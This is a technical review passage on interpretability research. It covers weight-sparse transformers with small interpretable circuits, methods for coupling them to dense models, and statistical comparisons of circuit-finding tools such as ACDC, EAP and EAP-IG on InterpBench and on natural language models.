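Researchers can also avoid superposition rather than create it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves a network less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons. The models learned to predict Python code without anyone choosing their algorithms in advance.

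After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target. They fixed each removed part at its average value. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those they found in a dense model with the same overall loss.

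One circuit with nine connections determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, much as the head in frac_prevs averages `is_x`, and a second head applies a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this circuit to predict, correctly, that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, although this doesn't prove that those models count brackets in the same way.

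*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined single weights instead of circuits. In sparse models, its automated method could explain up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that had a large effect on the loss, compared with at most 3% in dense models. Even in sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their more complex circuits were often spread over several neurons that also did other things.

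### What sparsity costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a given model size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the scaling problem and the amount of computation needed as limitations.

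Limiting a model's activations takes less compute than limiting its weights. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that pass information to each MLP through a small number of active features, chosen from a very large fixed set. They estimate that a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an equally capable dense one. The method makes features easier to identify but leaves the weights dense, so it doesn't produce the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found.

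### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer to translate activations between the two. During training, they ran hybrids that started in one model and continued in the other, and penalised the sparse model and the bridges if a hybrid's predictions differed from the dense model's.

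They tested the coupling on two tasks, using a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse model for each. In the first, they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, as after "while True", or a new line, as after "return True". The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

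These tests show that some signals in the sparse model correspond to directions that affect the dense one. They don't show that the two models use the same circuit, because the dense model could compute the signal differently and still respond to the change. Gao and colleagues chose the signals by hand and call the results preliminary.

A related experiment suggests that the circuits can differ quite a lot. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) took trained dense models and trained them further with sparser attention. It compared GPT-2's most important heads before and after this further training, on the Mary-and-John task and on comparing years, and also compared individual attention connections. The attention patterns matched better than chance, but only to a limited extent. The extra training had partly reorganised the computation, so a circuit found in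 the sparse version may not be the one the dense model used.

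## Do more realistic models change the verdict on interpretability tools?

Tests on more realistic models have produced a clearer ranking of circuit-finding tools, but this may be due more to the number of models than to their realism. Gupta and colleagues ran five tools on 16 SIIT models and found a difference that an earlier comparison on five circuits had missed. They ran only one of the tools on both the compiled and SIIT versions of the same tasks, and it tended to do worse on the latter. Their ranking agrees only partly with results from natural language models.

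### How the tools find circuits

ACDC tests each connection by replacing its signal with the signal from a second input, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. Each test requires a separate run of the network, and each decision depends on which connections have already been removed.

Subnetwork probing freezes the network's weights and puts an adjustable gate on every node. Gradient descent trains the gates to keep the output close to the original, while a penalty pushes them shut. The nodes whose gates stay open form the circuit. An edgewise version puts the gates on connections instead.

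Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of swapping each connection without making the swap. Suppose a connection carries the signal $m$ on the original input and $m'$ on the second input, and $L$ measures the error in the network's output. Its score is

$$(m' - m) \cdot \nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the signal. This treats the error as a straight line between the two signals. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every connection.

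EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces that single gradient with an average over several points between the two inputs. Gupta's team used ten points.

### What edge AUROC rewards

Each tool has a setting that controls how many connections it keeps. Varying this setting gives a curve of the share of true connections the tool keeps against the share of other connections it wrongly keeps. Edge AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen other one.

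Node-level probing doesn't score connections, so Gupta and colleagues count a connection as selected if the tool selects the nodes at both ends. This puts the tool at a disadvantage, because the circuit may not use every connection between its nodes.

A tool can also have a high AUROC and still produce a poor circuit. Suppose a network has 15 true connections and 235 others, and a tool ranks 15 wrong connections first and the 15 true ones next. Each true connection outranks 220 of the 235 others, so the AUROC is 0.94. Yet a circuit made from the tool's top 15 connections would contain no true ones.

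This is a practical problem on InterpBench, where true connections are rare. Tan and colleagues reran the five tools on 15 InterpBench models and one they added. ACDC's median AUROC was 0.979. But when they limited each circuit to the size of the true one, its median recall was 0.562, so it typically missed over 40% of the true connections.

### The same tasks in compiled and trained form

The most direct test of whether realism matters is to run a tool on a Tracr model and an SIIT model for the same task, as Gupta and colleagues did with ACDC. ACDC did at least as well on the Tracr model in almost every case when scored by nodes, and in all but five cases when scored by connections.

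They take this as a sign that circuits in SIIT models are harder to find. The result by connections supports this only weakly. If the comparison covered the 16 main tasks and Tracr won the other 11 outright, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Some of the 11 may be ties, which would weaken the evidence further. The benchmark's SIIT models also have extra heads outside the circuit, so ACDC may have had more wrong connections to reject.

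Comparing one tool's results on the two versions can show that a task became harder, but showing that the tools' ranking changed would require running all five on both.

### The ranking on 16 SIIT models

Gupta and colleagues ran all five tools on the SIIT models. The table compares ACDC with each of the others. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other tool, with ties counting as half.

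| Tool compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edgewise probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beats node-level probing and plain EAP, but the test doesn't show a difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. The paper also calls ACDC substantially better than edgewise probing, but the effect size of 0.541 is below 0.56, the paper's own threshold for a small effect. The general order has exceptions. On case 33, which checks whether a word has an odd number of letters, every tool except EAP beat ACDC.

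The paper names the Mann–Whitney U-test, which ignores that the tools ran on the same tasks, but its p-values seem to come from a paired test. The smallest p-value, for edgewise probing against EAP, is 0.000031. That is $2/2^{16}$, exactly what a paired signed-rank test gives when one tool wins on all 16 tasks. With an unpaired test, ACDC's advantage over node-level probing would have a p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.0004, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

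Conmy and colleagues had earlier compared ACDC with subnetwork probing on two Tracr models and three circuits in trained language models, and found no significant difference. With five circuits, a paired signed-rank test can't give a p-value below $2/2^5 = 0.0625$, even if one tool scores higher on all five. The later study may therefore have found a difference because it used more models, but that may not be the whole explanation, since the two tools' scores in the earlier study were also very similar. Running both tools on the 16 compiled models would help separate the effect of realism from that of sample size.

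### Small gradients

The ranking might also arise because SIIT models have very small gradients. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients may come from training the models until every swap gave the right answer. Subnetwork probing and EAP rely on gradients, whereas ACDC makes actual swaps. If natural models have larger gradients, ACDC's advantage may not carry over to them.

Training a network to perfection can make EAP's estimates wrong. For example, let $z$ be the network's margin in favour of the right answer, with loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose $z$ is 10 and swapping a connection would change it to −10. The loss would rise by 10. EAP multiplies the change in $z$, −20, by the slope at $z = 10$, which is about −0.000045, so it predicts a rise of 0.0009. EAP-IG uses the average slope at points along the way instead. At the ten points 9, 7, 5 and so on down to −9, the average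 is −0.5, which gives the correct rise of 10.

However, small gradients can lower the AUROC only if they shrink some connections' scores by a larger factor than others. Shrinking every score by the same factor would leave their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Uneven shrinkage could happen in an attention head that puts almost all its weight on one position. The softmax is nearly flat there, so the gradients for where the head attends are tiny, while those for what it copies can be normal in size. For subnetwork probing, weak gradients could let the penalty shut gates that the circuit needs, although trying different penalties should partly correct for this.

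The rerun by Tan and colleagues suggests that the handicap is less general than the first ranking implied. These are their results when they let the threshold take every available value:

| Tool | Median edge AUROC | Mean edge AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 |
| Edgewise probing | 0.855 | 0.847 |
| Node-level probing | 0.848 | 0.819 |

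Plain EAP scored close to the best tools on a typical task, but its lower mean suggests that it did badly on a few. It also ranked above edgewise probing, which had beaten it on every task in the original study. This may be partly because of how the curves were drawn. EAP's curve had a point for every distinct score, while the curves for ACDC and probing had at most 16 points plus the two ends. When Tan's team instead compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median. So changing the scoring procedure can reorder the tools even when the models are no more realistic.

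### Newer tools

Three tools from 2026 do well on InterpBench, but some of their success may depend on features of SIIT models that natural models lack.

Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes messages between related parts of an input graph, to predict circuits. They trained it on the signals and gradients for every connection in 25 models with known circuits, then tested it on the 16 models from their rerun. At the ten fixed sizes, its median edge AUROC was 0.946, versus 0.926 without message passing. The gap is modest, since each median varied by about 0.014 between random seeds. With every threshold included, the best configuration scored 0.945 and ranked below ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP. It scored 0.858 without message passing.

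The network's inputs include each connection's signal on two different prompts. SIIT pushes nodes outside the circuit towards constant outputs, so their signals should barely differ between the prompts. The network could learn to identify these nodes by that lack of variation, but this would be much less reliable in a language model, where components outside a circuit may vary because they do other work.

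The same concern applies to CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced as a cheaper way to find circuits. It makes no swaps. It records the activations $X$ of all the components and predicts each one from earlier components with a linear regression:

$$\min_A \; \|X - A^T X\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1.$$

The second term penalises nonzero coefficients, so only the most useful connections survive. The researchers tested the tool on InterpBench's 16 main models and its Mary-and-John model. They counted the connections that each tool wrongly added or left out:

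| Tool | Average errors | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso had the same error count as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 main models, and about 80% of its errors were missed connections. A nonlinear version averaged 2.84 errors but took 3.7 times as long. Regression detects dependence between activations, which need not be causal. In an SIIT model, dependence and causation should usually go together, because a constant node can't help predict anything. In a natural model, two components can vary together only because both respond to the same feature of the text. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some connections they found in GPT-2 small reflect spurious correlations.

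The language-model agent that Khan and colleagues built to explain circuits also had to assign each component one of five roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of four language models, it chose the right role for 79% of components. Always answering "mapper", the most common role, would have been right for 44%.

Success on these tasks doesn't always require causal tests. When the researchers removed the testing stage, Claude's score for roles fell only from 79% to 73%. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed steps. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same share as their own agent, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

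Causal testing seems to matter more on natural models. In the agent's test on Llama-3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly because it often mistook correlation for causation, while Claude got every component at least partly right.

### Do the rankings carry over to language models?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit-finding tools on four natural language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Let $m$ be the model's preference for one answer over another. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

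$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. A tool whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size would have a CMD of 0.1.

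The researchers also trained a model in the style of InterpBench for the Mary-and-John task, which they could score by edge AUROC. Here are the results for that task:

| Tool | InterpBench-style model: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
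| EAP with learned values | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Node version of EAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Node version of EAP | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Swapping each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

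Uniform gradient sampling learns gates on connections, much as edgewise probing does. The information flow routes method looks for components whose output resembles another component's input, without testing for cause and effect. The comparison omits ACDC and subnetwork probing, so it can't confirm that ACDC beats node-level probing.

Some results do agree between InterpBench and the language models. EAP-IG performs well on both, and the version that averages over inputs is the best overall on the language models. Tools that select whole nodes generally do poorly on both, partly because of how they are scored. The language-model benchmark counts all of a selected node's outgoing connections, and the InterpBench scoring also penalises node-level tools.

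The models agree much less on the order of the ten tools, leaving out the random scores. The rank correlation between the InterpBench-style model and GPT-2 is −0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Between the InterpBench-style model and Qwen it is 0.62. But it is only 0.31 between GPT-2 and Qwen, so a low correlation with one language model doesn't show that the synthetic model is unrealistic. These figures are rough because they come from ten tools and one task. Random scores got an AUROC of 0.44 instead of about 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little.

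Results on language models strengthen the suspicion that SIIT models handicap plain EAP. EAP has an average CMD of 0.08 over the benchmark's 11 combinations of language model and task, and EAP-IG, averaging over inputs, has 0.07. Tan and colleagues used the same kind of measure on their 16 SIIT models and found a much larger gap, 0.168 for EAP and 0.054 for EAP-IG. Someone relying on the SIIT results would overestimate how much EAP-IG's extra gradient calculations help on language models. The InterpBench-style Mary-and-John model doesn't show this gap, so the handicap may depend on the task or on the details of training.

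Tools can also rank differently on the same models depending on whether the metric measures behaviour or true connections. In the rerun by Tan and colleagues, edgewise probing had a CMD of 0.047, almost as good as ACDC's 0.043, although its median AUROC was far lower. Its circuits reproduced the behaviour, but it did not rank the true connections well. A good CMD on a language model is therefore not enough to show that a tool has found the circuit the model uses, and checking that still requires models with known circuits.

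Gupta and colleagues treat InterpBench as a minimum standard that any tool useful on language models should meet, as Lindner and colleagues do with compiled models. Swapping each connection separately may be an exception, since it scored worse than random on the InterpBench-style model but had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples than the others, which may have lowered its AUROC, and its success on GPT-2 did not carry over to Qwen. Still, anyone who used the InterpBench-style model to choose tools for GPT-2 would have rejected the one that did best there.
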